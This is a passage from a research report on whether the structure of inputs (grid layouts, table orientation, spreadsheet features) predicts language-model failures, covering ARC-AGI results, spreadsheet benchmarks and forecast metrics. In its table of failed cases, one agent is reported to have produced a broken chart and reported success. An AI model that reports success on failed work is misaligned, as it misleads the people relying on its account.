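and this takes the same effort whether the grid is 5 squares wide or 64. The model still has to write a correct parser and decide what the shapes mean, but it only has to get the parser right once, not after every move.

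### Scores in November 2026

By November, several companies had models near the top of the scale. These scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra got its 100% with the provider adapter, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports.

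ARC-AGI-2 consists of ordinary puzzles rather than games, so keeping a long history matters much less. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 solved 3% of them (*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*). Eighteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra solved 95.8%. Small systems that run offline also improved. Faisal reports a winning score of 91.25% in this year's competition, up from 24.03% the year before.

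The rise doesn't show why o3 failed. It may have misread the grids, or read them correctly and missed the rules. But a strong model can solve the puzzles even when the grids are written as text.

The two smaller models at the bottom of the table do fairly well on the puzzles but fail almost completely at the games. If reading a grid were their main difficulty, it should have lowered their puzzle scores too. However, the games have larger frames, and the low scores may be partly due to the harness.

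### Describing the frame instead of listing its squares

Banwait argues for the opposite conclusion, that models fail at ARC-AGI-3 mainly because they misperceive the grid. The argument rests partly on an experiment with the first frame of two games. Banwait compared nine ways of presenting a frame, using an answer key with seven points for each game, such as what the player controls, what the goal is and how to win. A clear and correct description of a point earned 2, and a misleading one lost 1, so the maximum for both frames was 28. Five of the nine were:

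| Presentation | Score out of 28 | Text tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every square, with lists of colours and objects | 3 | 3,500 |
| A simplified map | 8 | 100 |
| Computed relations, such as which objects the player can reach | 15 | 240 |
| Guesses about what each object is for | 20 | 380 |
| Map, relations and guesses together | 25 | 370 |

The increase from 3 to 25 with about a tenth of the text is much weaker evidence for layout than it appears, because Banwait seems to have graded the presentations themselves rather than a model's answers about them. A text that names the goal will score higher than one that lists squares, even if a good model could find the goal from either.

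The better presentations also contain more information than the frame, because a program had already worked out which objects the player could reach and which shapes matched after rotation. The comparison between drawn mazes and lists of open connections has the same problem. The simplified map, which comes closest to changing only the layout, scored 8.

Banwait knew which presentation was which when grading, and had developed the system on the same two games. The guesses were much less reliable on 23 other games. The program identified the player's character in 6 of 14 games and recognized 7 of 29 clickable handles. The computed relations don't have this reliability problem, because they follow directly from the grid.

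In another test, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of one game. When it received the frames as rows of numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and never reached the goal. When it received pictures, it finished in 12 to 24 actions, and with a written description and the ability to run code, it needed 6. A person needs about 10. This test is better evidence than the scores out of 28 because it measures what a model does and changes little besides the presentation, at least between numbers and pictures. However, it is a single trial on one level.

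Banwait also built a complete agent around an open Qwen model and ran it on the 25 public games with and without the descriptions.

| | Without descriptions | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Levels completed, out of 183 | 143 | 138 |
| Typical number of actions, relative to a person | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Average score | 59.4 | 63.5 |

The agent completed slightly fewer levels with the descriptions but wasted fewer actions. There was only one run with the descriptions and one without, and the runs differed in other settings too, so Banwait doesn't treat the 4-point gain as a measured effect of perception. Even without the descriptions, the agent had a picture of each frame, a grid of letters and a way to run code, and it completed more than three quarters of the levels.

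In the official offline competition, where the games are hidden, adding a lasting memory for goals, plans and findings raised the agent's score from 6.06 to 10.98. The agent reached its best score, 16.53, with the descriptions, but that version also included further changes to memory.

Another entry did far better with the same base model, the same type of graphics card and the same nine-hour limit. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent tests its ideas about a game with short series of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files that remain available when the conversation grows too long. Frieder also compressed the model and gave some versions extra training, and credits the result to the combination of many such choices. The gap between the two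 entries is hard to reconcile with the claim that perception determines the score, though it doesn't show that descriptions are useless.

### What is left for layout to explain

The third premise of the case for structural prediction was that the loss from implicit relations is large compared with other sources of difficulty. ARC-AGI-3 results limit how large that loss could be for GPT-6 Astra. With the provider adapter at maximum effort, the model scored 1.4 points below perfect, so misreading grids can't have lowered its score by more than that. Misreadings may have led to a few extra actions, but these don't affect the score once a model is comfortably faster than people. Changing the harness at the same effort changed the score by 36 points.

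The ceiling doesn't apply to the standard harness. A model that loses its earlier reasoning has to interpret the game again after every action, so it has more chances to misread a frame and no record of what it had worked out. Some of the 36 points may therefore come from repeated reading that good memory makes unnecessary. Showing the same games in two notations under both harnesses would settle this, but none of these studies did so.

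For tables, the third premise holds for the small models that Ma and colleagues tested, whose accuracy changed by as much as 59 points depending on the order of the cells. It looks doubtful for Claude Opus 4.6, which could access any column but couldn't combine columns.

Results on grids count against the fourth premise, that the loss persists in newer models and in systems with tools. Text frames of 64 by 64 squares no longer stop the best models, and the gains came from better models as well as from memory and code. Results on tables with a damaged layout support the premise more, since code helped only a little there. Tools help when the positions in the text are correct and the model only has trouble following them.

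Many companies also use cheaper models, or connect a strong model to software that discards its reasoning, and the early ARC-AGI-3 scores may be a better guide to how those systems perform. This makes failure hard to forecast from the input alone. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% in one harness and 98.0% in the other on the same games, and no measurement of the grids could have predicted that difference.

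## Spreadsheets in professional work

Most of the tables in the experiments so far had a single header row and no formulas. A workbook, the file that a program such as Excel saves, can hold many sheets, and a formula on one sheet can use cells on another. Suppose the stockroom table is on a sheet called Stock, and a sheet called Orders works out how many hinges will remain after an order of 12. The cell on the Orders sheet displays 3 and contains the formula

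```
=Stock!C3-B2
```

Suppose a spreadsheet cell displays 3, and its formula refers to cell C3 on another sheet. If software copies only displayed values into the prompt, the model receives the 3 without its origin. If the software copies the formula instead, the model has to look up C3 on the other sheet.

Merged cells cause a different problem. Someone might write each year only once, in a cell that stretches over two columns. In CSV, the sheet then looks like this:

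```
,2025,,2026,
Item,Spring,Autumn,Spring,Autumn
hinges,20,25,18,15
```

The 25 is the figure for autumn 2025, but the cell above that "Autumn" is empty. *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (2026) says merged cells are common in real spreadsheets and may cause its own method to misidentify headers.

Formatting may not reach the model. If a red fill marks discontinued items, the CSV text doesn't contain that fact, and counting separators can't recover it. This problem differs from the one in the first premise of the case for structural prediction, which was about relations that the text leaves implicit but a careful reader can still work out.

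Many benchmarks avoid these complications. According to *Towards Robust Real-World Spreadsheet Understanding with Multi-Agent Multi-Format Reasoning* (2026), they often use very regular tables, and some that include nested headers supply them only as text such as JSON, without the original layout and formatting.

### What professional files contain

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) collects 70 requests from professionals in 13 fields, each with the complete file it refers to. The 58 Excel workbooks and 12 CSV files hold 2.18 million filled cells. All but six of the workbooks have more than one sheet, and the largest has 60. The typical workbook has four of the 13 structural and formatting features the researchers looked for.

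They then listed what each task demands of the reader. A task can make several demands, and these are the six most relevant here:

| Demand | Tasks out of 70 |
|---|---|
| Apply rules, dates or exceptions | 50 |
| Connect several sheets | 41 |
| Calculate in several dependent steps | 29 |
| Choose the source that governs the answer | 24 |
| Read meaning from layout or formatting | 21 |
| Notice a wrong or unanswerable request | 14 |

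The models worked as agents with a terminal and spreadsheet software, and had up to an hour per attempt. The best of 20 configurations, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of attempts, and the median configuration passed 19.3%. Tasks have about 11 criteria on average, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. A model with an independent 91.6% chance of meeting each of 11 criteria would pass 38% of attempts.

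Garre and colleagues don't report pass rates by structural feature or by demand, so the benchmark doesn't show whether models fail more often when the answer depends on layout. Each task author started from a workflow in which leading models had failed them, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail on ordinary office requests. Layout or formatting matters in 30% of these tasks, but the share might be just as high among requests that models handle well, in which case it wouldn't help predict failures.

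### Tables that nobody marked

Excel lets a user mark a block of cells as a table, and the file then records the table's boundaries and column names. Many people skip this step and type headers and values into neighbouring cells. The result can look much the same on screen, but a program has to infer from the cells that there is a table.

*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tested three chat products on marked and unmarked tables. Its accuracy figures cover 72 questions about marked tables and 133 about unmarked ones.

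| Model | Marked tables | Unmarked tables |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 86% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 48% |

The gaps of 23 to 31 points are large and appear in all three products. Software can check for the mark before any model runs, so the mark is a usable structural feature.

However, the two groups contain different tables and different questions, and people who mark their tables may also keep them tidier. Many of the Excel questions require calculation, and these may be unevenly divided between the groups. The mark might not reach the model, because some software that loads spreadsheets keeps only the cell values. It would be easy to run a better test by marking a table in an existing workbook, changing nothing else, and asking the same question again.

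*Q&A on Any Spreadsheet Requires Interpreting Its Grid Structure* (Smoleń, 2026) comes closer to such a test. Smoleń's system cuts spreadsheets into short pieces of text, finds the pieces most relevant to a question and gives them to a language model. Smoleń ran the same 480 questions about real sheets through several versions of the system that wrote the pieces differently. For the stockroom table, one version might supply only "15" and another "Stockroom, hinges, Stock: 15".

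A human judge rated the answers from 1 to 5. The best existing method, which treats the first filled row of every sheet as its header, scored 3.43. A version with headers labelled by a small neural network scored 3.88, and one with human labels scored 4.01. The gains came mainly from sheets with nested headers, sheets with several tables, and tables where identifying a value requires both a row and a column header. On simple tables with one header row, all the methods did about equally well.

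This is good evidence that implicit headers cause some errors on real spreadsheets. But even with perfect labels, the average score was a point below the maximum. The search probably accounts for part of this gap, since the top result contained the answer only 46.5% of the time in the best version with automatic labels.

### Size and number of sheets

Shaik and colleagues found that models were more accurate on workbooks with more sheets, though one might expect these to be harder. Claude's accuracy rose from 65% on workbooks with one to three sheets to 81% on those with four to eight. GPT-5.5's rose from 64% to 89%, and Gemini's from 54% to 72%.

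They attribute the rise to a change in content. The small workbooks mostly contain unmarked tables and loose notes, while the medium ones contain more marked tables. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly on marked tables and 55% on unmarked ones, whatever the size of the workbook. If marked tables account for a fifth of the questions about small workbooks and four fifths of those about medium ones, the model will score 60% on small workbooks and 75% on medium ones, even though size has no effect. Comparing accuracy on unmarked tables alone across workbook sizes would test this explanation. Accuracy was higher still on workbooks with more than eight sheets, but a single 87-sheet workbook dominates that group.

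In *From Rows to Reasoning* by Gulati, Sen and colleagues (2026), medium-sized workbooks were the hardest. With a search system similar to Smoleń's, the best models scored 86% to 93% on workbooks with fewer than 5,000 rows, 62% to 65% on those with up to 20,000 and 66% to 72% on larger ones. The largest workbooks mainly held repetitive records, such as payrolls, and had simple questions. The medium ones often combined accounts from several linked sheets that resembled each other. Gulati and colleagues conclude that structural complexity matters more than size alone, though the questions changed along with the structure.

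In *FinSheet-Bench*, Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues (2026) did find that models tended to be less accurate on larger spreadsheets. They put invented figures into the layouts of real investment-fund spreadsheets and gave these to ten model configurations as comma-separated text. Average accuracy was 86.2% on the easiest file and 48.6% on the largest, which listed 152 companies in 8 funds. The 48.6% exaggerates the difficulty for current models because it includes the old GPT-3.5 Turbo, which couldn't fit six of the 24 files into its input and scored zero on them. If the largest file was one of the six, the other nine configurations averaged 54% on it.

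More funds also mean more work per question. Answering "What is the average entry value per fund?" requires calculating eight averages in the largest file, and one mistake can make the answer wrong. Ravnik and colleagues made variants of each file with different columns, but they also removed about a third of the rows, so the variants don't isolate the effect of layout.

The number of sheets does not reliably predict failure either. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) gives agents 321 tasks that involve editing business workbooks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 34.89% overall. A task counts as fully correct only if every cell in the finished workbook matches the reference.

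| Task | Sheets per workbook | Cells to change | Claude Opus 4.6: cells right | Claude Opus 4.6: tasks right | Gemini 3.1 Pro: tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a template | 1.2 | 66 | 92.0% | 52.6% | 28.9% |
| Complete a financial model | 15.3 | 1,165 | 89.7% | 34.0% | 31.0% |
| Find and repair errors | 21.1 | 657 | 50.4% | 12.0% | 7.0% |

Financial models have about 13 times as many sheets as templates, yet Claude got nearly the same share of cells right in both. Three of the eight language models, including Gemini, completed a larger share of the financial models than of the templates. Accuracy fell much more when the language models had to find and repair errors. The workbooks for that task have only a few more sheets than the templates, but the instructions don't give the locations of the errors.

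The errors must also cluster. If Claude made independent mistakes in 10% of cells, it would almost never get 1,165 cells right, but it completed a third of the financial models perfectly. A wrong reference can make every cell that depends on it wrong, so the number of cells in a task doesn't measure how many chances there are to fail.

### Rebuilding charts and pivot tables

Uniyal, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Future*, built tasks from real users' finished workbooks. Their "workbook time machine" removes formulas, charts or other objects, and the model's task is to put them back. These objects include pivot tables, which summarise data by grouping rows and totalling them, for example to show the stock on each shelf, and conditional formatting, which colours cells according to their values.

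The benchmark has 150 tasks. These are the ranges of average scores for six models, with partial credit:

| Object | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Charts | 50% | 61% |
| Formulas | 32% | 65% |
| Conditional formatting | 2% | 36% |
| Pivot tables | 0% | 10% |

Uniyal and colleagues attribute the near-zero scores for pivot tables to the number of decisions involved. A model has to identify the source data, choose the fields, decide how to combine the values and place the result. But a pivot table on the right sheet with the right source columns earns 30% of the marks even if everything else is wrong, so the scores suggest that most attempts produced no recognizable pivot table. A model that calculated the same totals with ordinary formulas would miss those marks, so the scores may partly reflect models using formulas instead of pivot tables.

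Trouble reading pivot tables is probably not the cause. Shaik and colleagues asked only five questions about existing pivot tables, but Claude and GPT-5.5 answered all of them correctly and Gemini scored 80%.

Performance also depended on the programming interface. On the shortest requests, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 18.7% of tasks perfectly when it used a Python library and 33.7% when it used VBA, Excel's own programming language. The workbooks and requests were the same in both cases, so their structure can't explain the difference.

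### What went wrong in individual cases

Garre and colleagues describe four failed attempts in detail, and *SpreadsheetBench 2* describes six by Claude Opus 4.6. The last column of this table gives the most likely cause of each failure.

| Task | What the agent did | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rent forecast | Missed three tenancies listed on another sheet | Finding evidence |
| Medical data dictionary | Found three of eight codes | Finding evidence |
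| Product certification | Overlooked the sheet that names the responsible party | Finding evidence |
| Equipment register | Missed a label inside a pasted diagram | Finding evidence, layout |
| Banking model | Wrote textbook formulas that pointed to the wrong rows | Layout |
| Colour conventions | Changed a value when only its colour was wrong | Formatting, misunderstood task |
| Debt-to-equity ratio | Copied a neighbouring formula that defined debt differently | Domain judgement |
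| Double counting | Found three errors but repaired only two | Domain judgement |
| Clustered chart | Produced overlapping bars and reported success | Multi-step work |
| Sunburst chart | Built a file with no usable chart | Multi-step work |

Wrong references in the banking model left only 3 of 73 cells correct and broke a formula elsewhere in the workbook. These errors resemble the failures in table lookup, because the agent identified the value it needed but not the row that held it. In the rent forecast, a filter hid one of the missing tenancies, so formatting may have contributed there as well.

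These examples are hand-picked, so we can't use their proportions to estimate how common each cause is. *SpreadsheetBench 2* also sorts Claude's failures more broadly and finds two leading causes, too little inspection of the workbook and choosing the wrong cells to change. These labels are loose, and don't always indicate a problem with layout. The debt-to-equity case counts as "wrong target selection", although the agent filled in the right cell using the wrong definition of debt. In the double-counting case, the agent found the error but left it in place, and this counts as "insufficient inspection".

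The workbook time machine has the largest error analysis, covering 1,858 failed attempts to carry out short requests using Python. The requested object was effectively missing in 62.3% of them, in the wrong place in 26.2%, and in the right form with wrong values in 11.6%. Uniyal and colleagues call the first two groups structural, but a missing chart doesn't show that the model misread the sheet. A wrong position is also ambiguous, because short requests often don't specify where the result should go. Multi-step work matters too, since scores fell sharply on tasks that required five or more objects.

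Shaik and colleagues also tested products on 120 longer analyses of Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. The best product in its default mode scored 59.3%. The common failures were mixing up values from different documents, inventing values, ignoring the specified method and miscalculating. In one case, a model chose the wrong kind of revenue and divided $945 million by $16 billion instead of $1.76 billion, an error that knowing the shape of the file wouldn't have helped predict.

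### Structural features that matter outside the laboratory

In realistic work, the evidence is strongest for headers, followed by unmarked tables. Smoleń's comparison used real sheets and kept the questions the same, and spelling out nested headers improved the answers. Unmarked tables are associated with much lower accuracy in three products, but nobody has shown that marking them would help.

The tasks of Garre and colleagues often contain evidence in formatting, comments and drawings, and the equipment case shows that an agent can miss it. How much this lowers accuracy is unknown. Links between sheets are even more common, but they did not appear unusually hard in *SpreadsheetBench 2*'s repair test. When references between sheets were broken, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 43.7% of the affected cells, which is in the middle of the range for ten types of error.

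Strong evidence for the reversal between tall and wide tables comes only from artificial tables and small models. None of these workbook studies compared the same sheet written in row-major and column-major order, so they can't show how much order matters in professional files. Order may matter less for agents, which can use code to look up a cell by its address. However, Garre and colleagues point out that a common way of loading a workbook into code drops its formats, comments and drawings. An agent that loads a workbook this way can find any value in the grid but would miss, for example, a red fill that marks a value as invalid.

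## How well structural features forecast failures

A company may know that models make more mistakes on unmarked tables. To forecast failures by flagging those tables, it also needs to know how many failures this rule would catch, how many false alarms it would raise, and whether a simpler rule would do as well.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a model answered 1,000 queries and got 100 wrong. Before the model ran, a structural rule flagged 200 of the queries as risky. The model got 30% of the flagged queries wrong, compared with 5% of the rest.

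| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 760 | 800 |

The rule catches 60% of the failures, but 70% of its warnings are false alarms.

Discrimination means how well a forecast separates failures from successes. The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher forecast risk than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left alone:

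(60/100 + 760/900) / 2 = 0.72

A forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed failure rates. The rule is perfectly calibrated here if it assigns a 30% risk to flagged queries and 5% to the others. A forecast of 10% for every query is also perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for choosing which queries to check.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, so lower is better. Forecasting 10% for every query gives

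0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.090

With the rule, the average is 0.21 for flagged queries and 0.0475 for the others, which gives

0.2 × 0.21 + 0.8 × 0.0475 = 0.080

Now suppose a new model halves both failure rates, to 15% and 2.5%. The rule's AUROC hardly changes, at 0.71. But if the company keeps the old probabilities, the rule's Brier score is 0.050, slightly worse than the 0.0475 from forecasting 5% for every query. With updated probabilities, the rule scores 0.045. A rule with outdated probabilities can therefore still rank queries well for a new model, so a forecast needs testing on new models as well as new tasks.

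### Rating what each question demands

Zhou and colleagues tested forecasts for individual questions, using 15 models and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated each question from 0 to 5 on their 18 scales, following a written guide with three examples per level. On the scale for attention and scanning, finding the only blue car among red ones is level 1, and finding everyone with glasses in a casual photo of 15 people is level 3. A 19th number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess is wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options.

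For each model, they trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict success from these 19 numbers. They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the question. The table gives the average AUROC, weighted toward the more accurate models.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
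| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the questions | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Average of word vectors | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

The ratings predicted results on new benchmarks better than the text-based predictors did, and the word vectors did no better than guessing there. The ratings' forecasts also stayed fairly well calibrated. The average gap between forecast and observed success rates was about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

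The last row is a useful baseline because a structural predictor that can't beat its three simple ratings isn't adding much. The ratings measure how unusual a question is, how long a person would need to answer it and how hard the answer is to guess. On new benchmarks, they close more than half of the gap between guessing and the full predictor's score.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the published version of the study, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The 88% figure may be a mislabelled AUROC, since the AUROCs for these two models on familiar tasks were 0.882 and 0.870. The difference between accuracy and AUROC matters because, in the made-up case, predicting success for every query would be 90% accurate and catch no failures.

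None of the scales measures layout. The attention and scanning scale comes closest, because its level rises with the number of distractors and the area to search. But a table of 256 cells would probably get the same level whether its text was row-major or column-major. If so, the predictor couldn't predict the reversal between tall and wide tables. The benchmarks could do little to test this anyway, because only 33 questions came from the data-analysis task and 34 from the one labelled spatial.

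The study didn't test forecasts for new models either. Each predictor learns from one model's results, so a new model has to answer many of the questions before anyone can forecast its failures. The predictors were also worse at telling successes from failures on new benchmarks than on familiar tasks, and the drop was largest for reasoning models. AUROC fell from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o, but from 0.853 to 0.710 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study. Zhou and colleagues think one reason is a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models.

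### Surprise, confidence and human guesses

Other forecasts use signals from the model itself. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* measures how improbable each token of the prompt is according to the model. If the model gave a token probability p, its surprisal is

−log₂ p

so a token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. A small classifier then predicts errors from surprisal and related measures. It detected errors much better than simpler summaries such as the average log-probability, which caught no errors at all for several larger models on the hardest data sets.

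But the test questions were about idioms, metaphors and phrases such as "Washington" for the American government, where particular words cause the difficulty. In a table, the difficulty may come only from how the entries are arranged. A random six-digit number is about equally improbable wherever it appears, so surprisal may be little help in detecting that a model has lost track of a column. Nobody has tested whether surprisal predicts failures on tables or graphs.

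*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains probes on a model's activations to predict, before the model starts answering, whether it will succeed. This requires access to the activations, which companies that use a model through a paid service usually don't have.

Asking the model how confident it is requires no such access. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tried this on tables. They gave a model one row at a time with a value missing and asked for the probability that the missing value was, for example, above the median. The model saw no labelled rows, so it had to rely on general knowledge.

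When given a description of a whole task and asked how well it would do, the model gave a comparatively unreliable answer. The spread of its predictions was a better guide to its performance, because a common failure is to give nearly the same probability for every row. Measuring the spread requires running the model but not knowing the correct answers.

On individual rows, GPT-4o-mini's probabilities were typically off by about 24 percentage points, and for many tasks they were consistently too high or too low. But predictions with probabilities near 0 or 1 were more often right than those near 0.5. Using the distance from 0.5 to predict errors gave an AUROC between about 0.4 and 0.9, depending on the task, and worked best on tasks the model was good at.

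People are not clearly better at predicting failures. Zhou and colleagues cite a forecasting challenge in which people did only slightly better than chance at predicting which questions GPT-4 would get right. They also cite evidence that human predictions become less reliable as AI systems become more capable.

### One table, many results

Ren and colleagues also found a limit on what structure can predict. They made 316 tasks from 31 data sets by hiding different columns in turn. In many data sets, a model predicted some columns very well and did worse than chance on others. Differences between data sets accounted for only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's scores and 13% in Llama 3.1 8B's.

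Tasks from the same data set have the same number of columns, the same notation, and prompts of about the same length. A feature that doesn't vary within a data set can explain only variation between data sets, so the number of columns could account for at most about 19% of the variation in this study, even if the data sets differed in nothing else.

Some columns are hard for any method to predict, so Ren and colleagues divided each score by that of XGBoost, a standard method that learns from labelled rows. The share of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's scores that lay between data sets then rose to 53%. Structure could explain more of the variation than before, but data sets also differ in subject, and the task involves estimating an uncertain value, not looking one up.

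### High scores from simple information

A high AUROC can also come from information that has little to do with the proposed explanation. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent tried two programming tasks ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% risk has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. Within either task its AUROC is 0.50, because it gives every attempt the same risk.

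A structural predictor also can't distinguish between attempts at the same task, because the input is identical in each one. This doesn't matter to someone choosing which tasks to check, but it makes the predictor useless for deciding whether to stop an attempt that is going badly.

A predictor can get an impressive-looking score just from knowing how hard each problem is. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) used the results of DeepSeek-R1's other attempts at a problem, usually only one, to predict whether the model would solve it. This predictor had an AUROC of 0.873 over 192,315 answers without using the question or the model's reasoning.

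Model identity is another strong predictor. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), predictors that tracked coding agents as they worked had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.63, not significantly better than length combined with model identity. A test of structural features that mixes weak and strong models has to include model identity as a baseline.

Forecasts made before a run can be good. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor that reached an AUROC of 0.841 on new programming tasks using fixed properties of each task, and 0.786 using the problem statement alone. However, *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), which covers 415,470 results from 17 benchmarks, warns that AUROC over individual results can be misleading, and that ranking tasks by difficulty gives a more cautious estimate of predictive performance.

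### Counting features of planning problems

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, come closest to testing structural features on new kinds of problem. Solving each of their problems means finding a series of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, such as stacking blocks in a given order. They trained a linear model on three kinds of problem to predict the length of the shortest solution from 28 features, such as the number of objects and the number of starting facts, then tested it on three other kinds.

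The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that a predictor put the problems in exactly the right order of difficulty.

| Predictor | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number of objects | 0.657 |
| 28 structural features | 0.707 |
| Number of unmet goals | 0.802 |
| Planning heuristic | 0.931 |

Counting the unmet goals predicted failures better than combining 28 features. The planning heuristic, which estimates the cost of a solution as if no action undid the effect of another, did best. Computing it requires working out every possible action, which is already part of solving the problem. In a wider test that left out each of seven kinds of problem in turn, the 28 features predicted failures better than the number of objects did on six.

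Structural features can forecast the difficulty of unfamiliar problems, measured by the length of the shortest solution, but a language model's failures also depend on other things. When Debnath and colleagues replaced the meaningful names in block-stacking problems with uninformative ones, a language model's success rate fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The problems had the same structure and solutions as before, so a purely structural predictor would have forecast no change.

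They also tested using difficulty scores to decide whether to give each problem to a language model or a conventional planning program. Which score they used mattered less than adjusting it to the particular model's results.

### What nobody has tested yet

The findings about layout have been tested even less as forecasts. The odds ratios for table shape describe only the data they were calculated from, and the 2023 regression on ARC features did slightly worse than always predicting failure. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* tested explanations for failures but did not test forecasts of them.

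*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) has a good design for measuring the effect of layout. It keeps the question and cell values fixed, and moves the relevant rows to five positions in the table or spaces them further apart. But someone has to find those rows before measuring their position, so for most questions a company couldn't check this feature in advance.

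As of December 2026, no published study seems to have fixed a set of layout features in advance and used them to forecast failures on both new items and later models.

### A study that would settle it

Such a study should start with ordinary requests from several organizations. Many benchmarks keep only questions that are hard for models, which distorts the failure rates a forecast has to match. The researchers would publish their features before running any model. For tables, the features could be the numbers of rows and columns, the order of the text, the number of header levels and whether the file marks the table's boundaries.

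They would then fit a rule to older models' results on some of the files and test it, unchanged, on other organizations' files and on models released later. Splitting the data by question would make the test too easy, because questions about the same workbook share most of their structural features.

The main baseline would use input length, the number of items and the model's identity. A second baseline could add difficulty ratings like those of Zhou and colleagues. Structural features would count as useful only if adding them improved both AUROC and the Brier score by a margin fixed in advance. Debnath and colleagues set a similar condition for a neural network they designed to estimate difficulty, and reported that the network did not meet it.

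The later models should include cheap and leading ones, with and without code tools. Each should run in more than one harness, given how much the harness changed GPT-6 Astra's scores in ARC-AGI-3. Some of the tables should appear in both row-major and column-major text, to test whether the features cause failures or only correlate with them.

The study would have to be fairly large. With 1,000 queries and 100 failures, as in the made-up case, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.72 extends about 0.05 in each direction. If the model failed half as often, the study would need about 2,000 queries for the same precision, and more if many queries concerned the same files.

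If the structural features add nothing once length and item count are in the baseline, the case for structural prediction fails in practice, even if layout causes some errors. If they improve forecasts only for cheap models, the fourth premise fails for the leading ones. The features may also keep ranking queries correctly from one model generation to the next while the predicted probabilities go out of date. The rule would then still be useful, but its users would need to test each new model on a sample of queries to update the probabilities.

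## Using structural features to plan tests and deployment

Structural features can help with planning tests even if they predict individual failures badly, because a test only has to cover the range of tables and graphs the model might receive, including wide tables. In deployment, someone has to decide how to handle each request, so the features must identify a group of requests that fail often enough to justify handling them differently.

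### Testing in more than one notation

A score from a single notation can be badly misleading. Take the earlier results of Ma and colleagues for two table shapes, with the averages added:

| Notation | 32 by 4 | 4 by 32 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row-major | 52.0% | 8.0% | 30.0% |
| Column-major, each header beside its values | 21.3% | 58.0% | 39.7% |
| Better order for each shape | 52.0% | 58.0% | 55.0% |

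A test that used only row-major text would give 30%, which is far from the actual figure for either shape. A company with only wide tables would get 8%, and one that picked the better order for each table would get 55%. Testing the second notation as well doesn't help much if the tester averages over shapes first, because the two notations' averages are only 10 points apart. A tester should therefore sample tables by shape and size, and report the worst notation and the spread for each group as well as the mean. Equal-sized groups help find weak spots, but an estimate of failures in real use has to weight each group by its share of real requests.

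The choice of notation can also change which model looks better. In McMillan's database tests, Kimi K2 beat DeepSeek-V3.2 by 82% to 73% with YAML but lost by 71% to 80% with Markdown. Across all four formats, they were nearly tied. Each score comes from about 100 runs, so much of this reversal could be chance, but someone who tested only YAML would have picked Kimi without knowing that Markdown gave the opposite result.

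The worst of several scores can be low partly by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of six notations, and the tester uses a different 100 items for each. The best and worst scores will differ by about 10 points on average. Using the same items in every notation reduces this noise and allows a paired comparison.

A stricter measure counts an item only if the model gets it right in every notation. In the earlier made-up example of 300 tables, accuracy was 68% in row-major text and 45% in column-major text, but the model answered only 40% correctly in both and 73% in at least one. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) estimates the chance that a model answers each question correctly across different formulations. An average of 60% could mean that the model always gets the same 60% of questions right, or that it has a 60% chance on every question. Asking again in another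 notation might expose an error only in the second case.

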